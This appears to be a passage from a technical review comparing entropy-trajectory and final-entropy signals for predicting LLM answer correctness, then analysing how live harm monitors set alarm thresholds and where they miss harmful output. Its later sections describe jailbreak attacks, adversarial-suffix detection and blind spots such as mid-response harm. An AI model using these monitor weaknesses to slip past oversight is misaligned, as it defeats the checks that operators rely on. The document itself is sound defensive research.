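Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, tested whether a model is more often right when its uncertainty about the answer never grows as it reasons. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 300 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems:

1. The model writes one solution, called a chain, and a program splits it into steps, 4.9 on average.
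2. After each step, the model completes the solution five times from that point, with some randomness.
3. A program extracts the five answers and computes their entropy, with the share of completions that give each answer as its probability.

Entropy ranges from 0, when all five answers are identical, to 1.61, when all five differ. A chain is monotone if its entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. A chain whose entropy is zero throughout therefore counts as monotone, although its Mann-Kendall S is zero. Zhao also counts the rises, or "violations", in each chain. The count uses only neighbouring steps, while S uses every pair of steps.

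Of the 300 chains, 221 were monotone, and 152 of those (68.8%) gave the right answer, compared with 37 of the other 79 (46.8%). The odds ratio was 2.50 (p = 0.0005). The total drop in entropy from the first step to the last was not significantly correlated with correctness (rank correlation −0.059, p = 0.31), and the average drop was slightly larger for wrong answers (0.68) than for right ones (0.59). Zhao concluded that the shape of the entropy decline matters, but not its size.

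The gap in accuracy was 11.5 percentage points on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and 33.3 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. But in three further runs on 300 GSM8K problems, with different random seeds, the gap ranged from 5.2 to 13.8 points, well below the original 21.9.

Zhao's own comparison of monotonicity with final entropy is closer than the conclusion suggests. If an operator accepts only the 73.7% of answers with the best scores, accuracy is 68.8% with monotonicity and 65.2% with final entropy. But exactly 73.7% of chains are monotone, so this cut-off suits monotonicity. Averaged over all cut-offs, the error rate is 0.311 for monotonicity and 0.313 for final entropy. Ranking answers by chain length alone, shortest first, gives 0.310.

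### The preregistered reproduction

Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, repeated the experiment on the complete GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets. The four models were Zhao's Qwen model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the long reasoning traces of a larger model. That makes eight combinations of model and test set, or cells. Before the main runs, Cochran registered five analyses:

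- whether monotone chains are more accurate
- whether the total drop is unrelated to correctness
- whether accuracy falls as violations increase
- how large the accuracy gap is in the distilled model
- whether a filter that combines violations with final agreement lets through fewer wrong answers than monotonicity alone

The accuracy gap replicated in all six cells with standard models. For Qwen, it was 9.6 points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500, close to Zhao's full-scale figures despite several differences in method. More violations were associated with lower accuracy in all eight cells. The filter also helped in both Qwen cells, by 1.4 and 15.5 points.

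The claim about magnitude held only partly. On GSM8K with Qwen, the setting Zhao had tested, the total drop again had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.018), but on MATH-500 with the same model, the correlation was 0.414.

Cochran then used AUROC to compare how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. This comparison was not preregistered.

| Model and test set | Accuracy gap, points | Monotone or not | Violation count | Final entropy | Total drop |
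|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 9.6 | 0.591 | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.486 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 27.5 | 0.569 | 0.690 | 0.771 | 0.738 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 20.7 | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.612 | 0.517 |
| Mistral, MATH-500 | 7.5 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.701 | 0.668 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 21.9 | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.728 | 0.589 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 21.9 | 0.568 | 0.675 | 0.774 | 0.730 |
| Distilled, GSM8K | 48.9 | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.812 | 0.779 |
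| Distilled, MATH-500 | 10.0 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.786 | 0.758 |

Final entropy has a higher AUROC than the yes-or-no flag in all eight cells. In four of them (both distilled cells and the MATH-500 cells for Qwen and Llama), even a perfect flag raised equally often would have had a lower AUROC than final entropy. A flag cannot rank chains within the flagged or unflagged group, so its AUROC is limited when few chains are monotone. For example, only 17 of the distilled model's GSM8K chains were monotone, and the flag's AUROC would have been 0.52 even if all 17 had been correct.

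The violation count allows a fairer comparison with final entropy because it takes many values. Final entropy outperforms it in seven of the eight cells, the exception being Qwen on GSM8K. The differences are small for the standard models on GSM8K, at most 0.028 in either direction, and larger on MATH-500, at 0.06 to 0.10. When Cochran instead averaged the error rate over cut-offs, as Zhao had done, final entropy outperformed the count in six cells.

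Even this lead is partly due to how Cochran grades the answers. Cochran grades the most common answer among the five completions after the last step, and the same five completions determine the final entropy. When they disagree, the entropy is high and the most common answer is more likely to be wrong by chance. For 100 of Qwen's MATH-500 problems, Cochran could instead grade the answer in the original solution. Final entropy's AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.698, while the violation count's stayed at 0.660. The lead shrank from 0.112 to 0.038, which could easily be chance with 100 problems.

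### How a trend can stand in for an endpoint

Suppose every step changes the entropy by the same amount d, up or down. After N steps with v rises, the final entropy is

H_N = H₀ + (2v − N)d, where H₀ is the entropy at the start.

If every step raised or lowered entropy by the same amount, the number of rises would determine the final value for chains with the same starting entropy and number of steps. Real steps differ in size, so the relationship is looser, but a chain with more rises still tends to end higher.

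Four invented chains show what follows if only the final entropy matters:

| Chain | Entropy after each step | Rises | S | Total drop | Final entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.33, 0.95, 0.50, 0 | 0 | −6 | 1.33 | 0 | right |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | right |
| C | 0.50, 0.95, 0.50, 0 | 1 | −3 | 0.50 | 0 | right |
| D | 1.61, 0.67, 0.50, 0.95 | 1 | −2 | 0.66 | 0.95 | wrong |

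Monotonicity looks informative because both monotone chains, A and B, are right, while only one of the other two is. The total drop in entropy looks useless because the wrong chain, D, drops further than B and C. This matches Zhao's pattern, but the final entropy alone separates the right answers from the wrong one. Chain C is right despite a rise in entropy, and the rise in D matters only because no later fall reverses it. The Mann-Kendall count does worse than the monotonicity flag in one respect, since it ranks B, which was certain from the start, below D.

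Chain B also suggests why the total drop failed on GSM8K. On an easy problem, the answer may be nearly certain after one step, so entropy can't fall much further. If all chains started at the same entropy, the total drop would rank them exactly as the final entropy does. Chains on harder problems probably start at more similar entropies, and the two scores do have similar AUROCs on MATH-500.

Comparing chains that end at the same entropy separates the effect of the trend from that of the endpoint. A regression that includes both partly does this. In Cochran's data, final entropy had the largest coefficient in every cell, between −0.55 and −1.43 on standardised variables, while the coefficient for monotonicity was between −0.11 and 0.47. In Zhao's 300 problems, monotonicity had the larger coefficient, at 0.36 compared with −0.07 for final entropy. The trend may therefore add information in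 some settings, but final entropy was the stronger predictor in Cochran's larger study.

Neither score can detect the error when a model becomes steadily more certain of a wrong answer, which happened in 69 of Zhao's 221 monotone chains. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) proves more generally that a sequence of entropies does not determine which answers the model favoured.

### Cut-off solutions and the distilled model

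Cochran limited each solution to 600 tokens, which cut off 36% of Qwen's solutions on MATH-500. Zhao used a limit of 512 tokens and doesn't report how many solutions it cut off, but the same limit cuts off 45% in Cochran's setup. A solution that is cut off has usually not settled on an answer, so its final entropy is high. Long solutions also tend to come from hard problems, which the model gets wrong more often. Truncation could therefore make both the final entropy and the total drop look more predictive of errors than they are.

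To check the effect of truncation, Cochran reran the cell with a limit of 1,280 tokens, which reduced truncation to 3.2%. The correlation between total drop and correctness did not weaken, and its 95% interval moved from 0.34–0.49 to 0.42–0.57. Since the drop depends on the final entropy, truncation probably doesn't explain why the final entropy predicts correctness either.

The last recorded entropy doesn't always come from the end of the solution. Once the model has given its answer, the five completions are often empty, and the program uses the entropy from the previous step instead. In a sample of 100 problems, this happened in 65 of the 67 finished solutions and none of the 33 truncated ones, so "final entropy" measured slightly different things in the two groups.

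The yes-or-no flag failed on the distilled model. Only 1.3% of its GSM8K chains and 0.6% of its MATH-500 chains were monotone, so the accuracy gaps in the table are based on just 17 and 3 monotone chains. The model's longer chains have more chances to rise, which explains only part of the low rate. On GSM8K, 56% of Qwen's chains were monotone, and they typically had four transitions between steps. If transitions are independent, that corresponds to a rise in about 13% of them. At that rate, 37% of chains with seven transitions, typical of the distilled model, would still be monotone. A rate of 1.3% requires a rise in almost half of the transitions.

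The model's accuracy on GSM8K was 34%, far below its usual level. Cochran attributes this to the 600-token limit, but in a sample of 50 problems that limit cut off fewer than one in five of the model's GSM8K solutions, too few to explain why two thirds of the answers were wrong. The completions had a separate limit of 150 tokens, and on GSM8K the program takes the last number in each completion as the answer. Because the model reasons at length, the program may often have marked it on a number from the middle of a calculation. Such numbers would also vary between completions, so the high AUROCs for final entropy in the distilled cells may partly reflect unfinished text.

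### Other comparisons of the end with the course

Studies of other signals also mostly favor the final value. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Confidence at the last step predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85. Averaging confidence over the whole task or its last few steps did no better, and neither did using running extremes, but Li and colleagues did not test a trend statistic.

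*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used activations, which makes its result more relevant to internal monitors. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier given only the activation just before the final answer had an average AUROC of 0.81 across layers. Adding the change over the last step raised it to 0.83. The change from the first step to the second gave 0.63 on its own. The paper argues that correctness depends on how the model reaches its final state as well as on the state itself, but a gain of 0.02 is weak support for that.

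More elaborate tracking of a single score doesn't seem to help much either. Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, updated an estimate of eventual success as each new score arrived. The probabilities became more accurate, but the ranking was worse than the best simple baseline's in eight of nine settings.

Some evidence favors the trend. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, found that on programming problems a model rarely solves, its wrong solutions had higher average confidence than its right ones. They score each solution by its final confidence minus a multiple of its initial confidence, which rewards a rise. Picking the best-scoring solution raised accuracy on a programming benchmark from 65.7% for a single attempt to 69.7%. Neither result compares the score with final confidence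 alone, so it is unclear whether subtracting initial confidence helped.

In the probes of Chrabąszcz and colleagues, the end of the series mattered most for detecting harmful answers, but the most important features for detecting mathematical errors described volatility, such as how often the score crossed its own mean. The two tasks shared none of their ten most important features. Even within mathematics, then, the advantage of the final value depends on the signal.

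### What carries over to harm monitors

A harm monitor that uses a trend score should undergo the same comparison with the final value of the series. If most responses start with similar harmfulness scores, those that rise will also tend to end high, and tau could separate harmful from harmless responses without adding any information beyond the final score. Truncation also matters because a response that reaches its token limit may stop before the harmful part or before a closing refusal.

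For a long response, however, the mean over the last fifth of the series is a better endpoint to compare with tau than the value at the last token. The last value appears in 2/n of all pairs, which is 40% for five reasoning steps but only 0.4% for 500 tokens. In a long series, 36% of the pairs include at least one value from the last fifth. The entropy in these two studies needs less smoothing than single-token scores because each value is already based on five completions of the text so far.

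The numerical results do not apply to detecting harm in responses. The typical chain in Cochran's cells has only three to nine values, too few to estimate serial correlation or to give a Mann-Kendall test much power. Predicting correctness also favours the final value, because a solution ends with the answer that determines whether it is right. Harm can occur in the middle of a response, where both a final score and a trend test would miss it.

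The final value is also available only after the model finishes reasoning. In the research tasks that Li and colleagues studied, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point. Zhao reported that the first two changes in entropy recovered 76% of the accuracy gap, but in Cochran's Qwen experiments they recovered 50% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH-500.

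## From a trend statistic to an alarm during generation

A live monitor has to turn its score series into a decision, often before the response is finished. Raising an alarm whenever the Mann-Kendall test's p-value falls below 0.01 would not limit false alarms to 1%, even if every p-value were exact.

### A p-value is not a false-alarm rate

A trend test's p-values are calculated for series without a trend, so they match the false-alarm rate on harmless responses only if those responses have no trends. For dependent series, Romano and Tirlea take "no global trend" to mean that the series is stationary, with statistical properties that stay the same throughout. There is little reason to expect harmless text to meet this condition, because an answer may open with a summary, continue with code and end with advice, and a probe may score each part differently.

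Suppose 5% of harmless responses have a real upward trend in their scores, and a perfectly corrected 1% test detects 80% of those trends. The false-alarm rate is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 5%. A stricter threshold quickly removes alarms caused by chance trends but not those caused by real ones, which are easy to detect in a long response. A large p-value doesn't show that a response is harmless, since a response that is harmful throughout can also produce one.

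The problem is worse when harmful responses are rare. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 80% of the harmful ones at a 1% false-positive rate raises 80 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones per million responses. That may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the response to a second classifier, but not if it cuts the user off. The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.008% for half of the alarms to be correct.

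A one-sided trend test meets the target false-alarm rate of 0.008% with a Z threshold of about 3.8. That far into the tail, even a lag-1 correlation of 0.06, the median Villani and colleagues measured for output entropy, would more than double the false-alarm rate in long series. A correlation of 0.5 would raise it to about 1.5%, over 180 times the target.

### Testing after every token

A monitor that can stop a response has to test it repeatedly. If the scores are independent, each new one changes S by an independent amount, as in the derivation of its variance, so S behaves like a random walk with growing steps. The values of Z after m and n tokens (with m < n) have a correlation of about (m/n)^1.5. Consecutive tests therefore nearly always agree, but over hundreds of tokens Z has many chances to cross the threshold.

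If an operator tests for an upward trend at the 1% level after every token from the 20th to the 500th, roughly 20% of trendless responses will trigger a false alarm, according to a standard approximation for random walks. That share would approach 100% if the responses continued indefinitely.

Simulations of other tests show the same effect. In *Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers* (2020), repeated 5% t-tests on overlapping samples of up to 100 observations raised a false alarm in about 23% of runs without drift. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) notes that overlap keeps the rate lower than it would be for independent tests, but it is still far above 5%.

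*Surface Temperature Trend Estimation over 12 Sites in Guinea* (2020) describes the "sequential Mann-Kendall test", which climate researchers use to date the start of a trend. The test computes one curve forwards through the record and another backwards, and takes the point where they cross as the start. The backward curve requires a finished record, so the test can't serve as an alarm during generation.

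### Many layers and many responses

An operator who tests each of 32 layers at the 1% level, and raises an alarm if any test finds a trend, would flag 28% of trendless responses if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the true false alarm rate is between 1% and 28%. Dividing the level of each test by 32 keeps this rate below 1% whether or not the layers are independent, but makes each test stricter than necessary when the layers mostly agree.

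This problem also arises in groundwater regulation, in a form close to live monitoring, because a landfill operator tests many wells for many chemicals and must act on any failure. ASTM (2017), the standards body, warns that with hundreds of comparisons, each run at the 1% level, at least one failure per monitoring event is practically guaranteed. Guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) combines the tests with retesting and also covers trend tests. EPA's *Fact Sheet–Statistical Analysis of Data at RCRA Facilities* lists a site-wide false-positive rate and a minimum statistical power among the design criteria. The equivalent for a language model would be a false-alarm rate for the whole response, across all layers and tokens.

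Climatologists face a related problem when they test for trends at many locations on a map. *Controlling the proportion of falsely-rejected hypotheses* describes 51-year trends at 3,024 locations in the northern hemisphere. Testing each location at the 5% level would find about 150 significant trends by chance alone. A field significance test checks whether the map as a whole shows more significant trends than chance would produce. This map did (p < 0.001), but the test does not identify which locations changed.

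Wilks (2016), in *The Stippling Shows Statistically Significant Gridpoints*, recommends identifying them by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are spurious. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no larger than iq/m, where i is its position and q is the tolerated share, and counts that result and all those before it as significant. Wilks reports that spatial correlation affects the method only modestly.

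Testing many layers resembles testing for field significance, because the operator wants one decision about the response and seldom cares which layer produced it. False-discovery control suits a nightly review of finished traffic, but a live monitor can't wait for the rest of the day's p-values. With a million responses and q = 0.5, flagging 160 of them requires each of their p-values to be at most 160 × 0.5/1,000,000, or 0.00008, the same 0.008% as before. If the p-values come from a trend test, the procedure limits the share of flagged responses that have no trend, so a harmless response with a real trend counts as a correct discovery.

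### Cumulative sums

Engineers have designed alarms for streams of data since the 1950s. The best-known is Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It adds up how far each value exceeds a reference level and starts again whenever the total would fall below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + uₜ − k).

Here uₜ is the standardised score, k is an allowance for ordinary variation, and the monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. Each token requires a few arithmetic operations. Unlike a trend test, a CUSUM compares the scores with an outside baseline, so it can detect a response that is harmful from the first token or only in the middle.

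*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) applies a CUSUM to the output entropy along a prompt to detect machine-optimised suffixes that attackers append to harmful requests. The baseline is the median entropy along the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions to the model. On 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts of similar perplexity, the detector has an AUROC of 0.88 with Llama-2-7B, while overall perplexity is no better than chance. The last token at which the CUSUM statistic W was zero estimates where the suffix starts. 79.6% of the alarms fall inside the suffix.

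The main experiments set k to zero, which makes the score sensitive to prompt length. If harmless entropies fluctuate independently around the baseline, the highest W in a prompt grows with the square root of its length, so a prompt four times as long scores about twice as high. Attacks with a suffix may be longer than the harmless prompts, and matching perplexity does not control for length.

*SafeDream* (2026) runs a CUSUM over conversation turns, using the average log-odds of risk in harmless conversations as its baseline. Its stated aim is to detect a rising trend in risk, but a conversation whose risk stays slightly above the baseline throughout can also trigger an alarm, because the small excesses add up.

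*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026), the most careful study of detection delay, covers false statements rather than harm. It compares detectors that use text statistics and token probabilities as a response arrives. Their thresholds all allow an average of one false alarm per 100 correct tokens.

| Detector | Delay when it catches the error, tokens | Share of errors caught |
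|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

Itkin attributes 12.9 of the 19 tokens between the slowest and the fastest detector to a better score for each token and 4.5 to accumulating the scores. If each missed error counts as a delay until the end of the text, the average delays are 56 to 66 tokens. The allowed false-alarm rate, one per 100 tokens, is also high. The responses average about 120 tokens, so this rate amounts to more than one false alarm per response. Itkin points out that a rate of 1% per response would require about 0.01% per token.

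### Tests valid at any stopping time

Another approach uses a significance test that is safe to check at every token. The monitor bets against the null hypothesis, starting with a stake of 1 and betting on each new score at odds that are fair if the null hypothesis is true. If it is true, the probability that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1% by Ville's inequality, however often anyone checks.

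Such a test is easy to build from ranks when the scores are independent and have no ties. The rank R of the kth score among the first k is equally likely to be any number from 1 to k, so 2R/(k + 1) averages 1 and can serve as a fair payoff that is larger when scores rise. For the six invented scores of the first section, the payoffs multiply to 4.9, which corresponds to a p-value of at most 0.21, compared with 0.028 from the ordinary one-sided test. If the score rises at every token, the stake reaches 100 after 11 tokens, while an ordinary 1% test applied only once needs five. Other payoffs could be faster, but a test that allows unlimited checking has to lose some power.

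The guarantee also no longer holds if the scores are serially correlated, since a high rank then makes another high rank likely. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that the log-probability of each token is the wrong signal to watch. In its sanity check on synthetic token streams, an older monitor that uses this signal and a similar betting argument raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy streams.

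### Thresholds calibrated on harmless responses

An operator can avoid most of this theory by running the complete monitor on known harmless responses and counting how many it flags. Schirmer and colleagues test this approach on a score sₜ for how safe the output is so far. The alarm sounds the first time sₜ falls below a threshold λ. A harmless response counts as a false alarm if this happens at any step, so the calibration takes account of repeated checking. One version of their method, conformal risk control, picks the highest λ that satisfies

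(false alarms + 1)/(harmless responses + 1) ≤ target rate.

With 999 harmless responses and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. A stricter version uses an upper confidence bound on that rate instead of its average.

They compare both with two versions of a betting test, which estimates from labelled data how much more likely the scores so far are in unsafe responses than in safe ones. On mathematics problems, the version with the theoretical threshold exceeded its permitted rate at targets of 5% and 10% for one of the two models, probably because the likelihoods were only estimates. The other methods stayed within their limits. On harmful text, no method was consistently best. The simple thresholds caught the largest share on FineHarm, where the scores came from a classifier trained for token-by-token detection. On a set of red-teaming conversations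 scored by Llama Guard, a betting test caught the largest share, but no method caught 80%.

The simple thresholds also raised their alarms earlier, but the average delay covers only the unsafe responses that each method catches, so a method that catches more difficult cases may look slower. The choice of score made a larger difference. When the team replaced an external checker with the model's own token probabilities, the share of wrong solutions caught at a 30% false-alarm rate fell from over 90% to about 50%. None of the experiments used activations.

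Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, calibrate a repeated test for monitoring patients through their smartphones. They simulate data without a change, record the smallest p-value in each monitoring period of 7 or 14 days, and set the threshold at the 10th or 20th percentile of those minima. This keeps the false alarm rate close to the target, while unadjusted 5% tests produce too many false alarms over the longer period and a Bonferroni correction makes the test too cautious. Their main simulations draw each day's data independently, which would be a poor model of token scores. A language-model operator can instead calibrate the threshold on real harmless responses.

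Calibration works only while traffic stays similar to the calibration data. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), a short discussion article without experiments, argues that this assumption is hard to justify for deployed models, because users adapt to earlier answers and developers update the models. It recommends a second alarm that monitors the stream of completed interactions for a change in behaviour. When this alarm sounds, the operator may have to suspend the old guarantees and recalibrate.

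### A five-token deadline

Some stopping rules use the timing of a signal without a trend test. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) compare the output scores of words typical of compliance, such as "Sure", with those of words typical of refusal, such as "Sorry". If the refusal words do not score higher within five tokens, the rule stops the response and substitutes a standard refusal.

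The rule lowers the share of successful attacks from 39.6% to 13.1% across four models and three kinds of attack, with 60 harmful prompts for each combination. The effect depends heavily on the attack. The success rate falls from 58% to 3% for DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional scenario, but stays at 17% for an attack spread over several turns.

The rule raises no false alarms on plain harmless questions. This is surprising, because a model would not normally refuse such a question and so should miss the deadline too. Refusal words may briefly lead in ordinary answers for unrelated reasons, since Park and colleagues find that the sign of the margin on harmless prompts depends on format. When they put harmless requests into the attack formats, the rule stops 46.0% of them. Adding a condition on the margin before the first token reduces this to 12.6%, but the rule then lowers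 attack success by 17.1 percentage points instead of 26.5. They call the rule a behavioural probe, not a complete defence.

Timing predicts whether an attack succeeds only slightly better than level does here. The step at which refusal words first take the lead has an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.771 for the average margin over the first five tokens.

### A running Mann-Kendall monitor

No published monitor seems to run a Mann-Kendall test on internal signals during generation, so its behaviour has to be worked out. The simplest design tests only the last w scores:

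1. Store the last w unsmoothed scores.
2. When a new score arrives, subtract the oldest score's comparisons from S and add the new score's comparisons.
3. Raise an alarm if S exceeds a threshold and the recent average score is also high.

Each update takes 2(w − 1) comparisons, or 126 for a window of 64 tokens. This is more computation than a CUSUM requires but negligible compared with running the probe, which may have hundreds of thousands of parameters. The condition on the average score prevents alarms on harmless responses whose scores rise but remain very low.

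To set the threshold, the operator records the highest S in each of several thousand harmless responses and picks a value that only 1% of these maxima exceed. A threshold that 1% of all windows exceed would flag far more than 1% of responses, because each response contains many windows. Longer responses contain more windows, so the operator must either accept more false alarms among them or set thresholds by length.

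The delay is easy to estimate for a clean jump, where every score after the jump is higher than every score before it. Once d scores from after the jump have entered a window of w scores, S averages d(w − d). The table assumes an alarm when Z reaches 4, which is close to the threshold needed for a 1% false-alarm rate per response with independent scores, 500 tokens and a window of 64.

| Window | Comparisons per token | Highest average Z after a jump | Tokens until average Z reaches 4 |
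|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 | 2.8 | never |
| 32 | 62 | 4.1 | 14 |
| 64 | 126 | 5.9 | 14 |
| 128 | 254 | 8.4 | 18 |

Serial correlation makes this much harder. With a lag-1 correlation of 0.5, harmless responses would raise the threshold to a Z of roughly 6. The average Z in a 64-token window never reaches that threshold, and a 128-token window would take about 30 tokens to reach it. By comparison, a 16-token mean with its threshold halfway between the old and new levels reacts to the same jump after about eight tokens.

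The trend signal also fades once the window contains only high scores. S then averages zero again, even though the text may still be harmful. A trend alarm therefore has to trigger an intervention immediately, and it has to be paired with a monitor that tracks how high the scores are.

### What the analytic corrections still add

A threshold set using harmless responses already accounts for serial correlation, repeated testing and ordinary harmless trends. With one signal and a fixed window, applying the same correction factor to every response would not change any alarms.

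The corrections are more useful when an operator combines different signals. In long trendless series, the standard deviation of the uncorrected Z is about 4.4 for a signal with a lag-1 correlation of 0.9 and 1.06 for one with 0.06. If a monitor applied one threshold to the larger of the two Z values, nearly all of its false alarms would come from the first signal, and it would seldom react to the second. Corrected values are on a common scale. Standardising for length similarly lets one threshold serve finished responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens. Calibrating each signal and length separately also works, but each combination needs its own harmless responses.

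The corrections can also reduce how much data is needed. About ten of 1,000 harmless responses should exceed a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, so the true rate could easily be a third higher or lower. For a rate of 0.008%, conformal risk control needs at least 12,499 harmless responses, and seeing 100 false alarms would take 1.25 million.

An operator with less data could assume that Z follows a normal distribution among harmless responses and estimate only its standard deviation. With 500 responses, the typical error in that estimate is about 3%, which changes the false-alarm rate at a threshold of Z = 3.8 by a factor of about 1.6. Assuming a normal distribution is the greater risk, because a few harmless responses with real trends would produce many more extreme values than that distribution predicts.

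Even this shortcut doesn't need a formula for serial correlation, since the operator can measure the spread of Z directly. The formulas are needed when there are few responses but each one is long. Twenty responses of 5,000 tokens each provide 100,000 scores for estimating the correlation between neighbouring scores, but only twenty values of Z.
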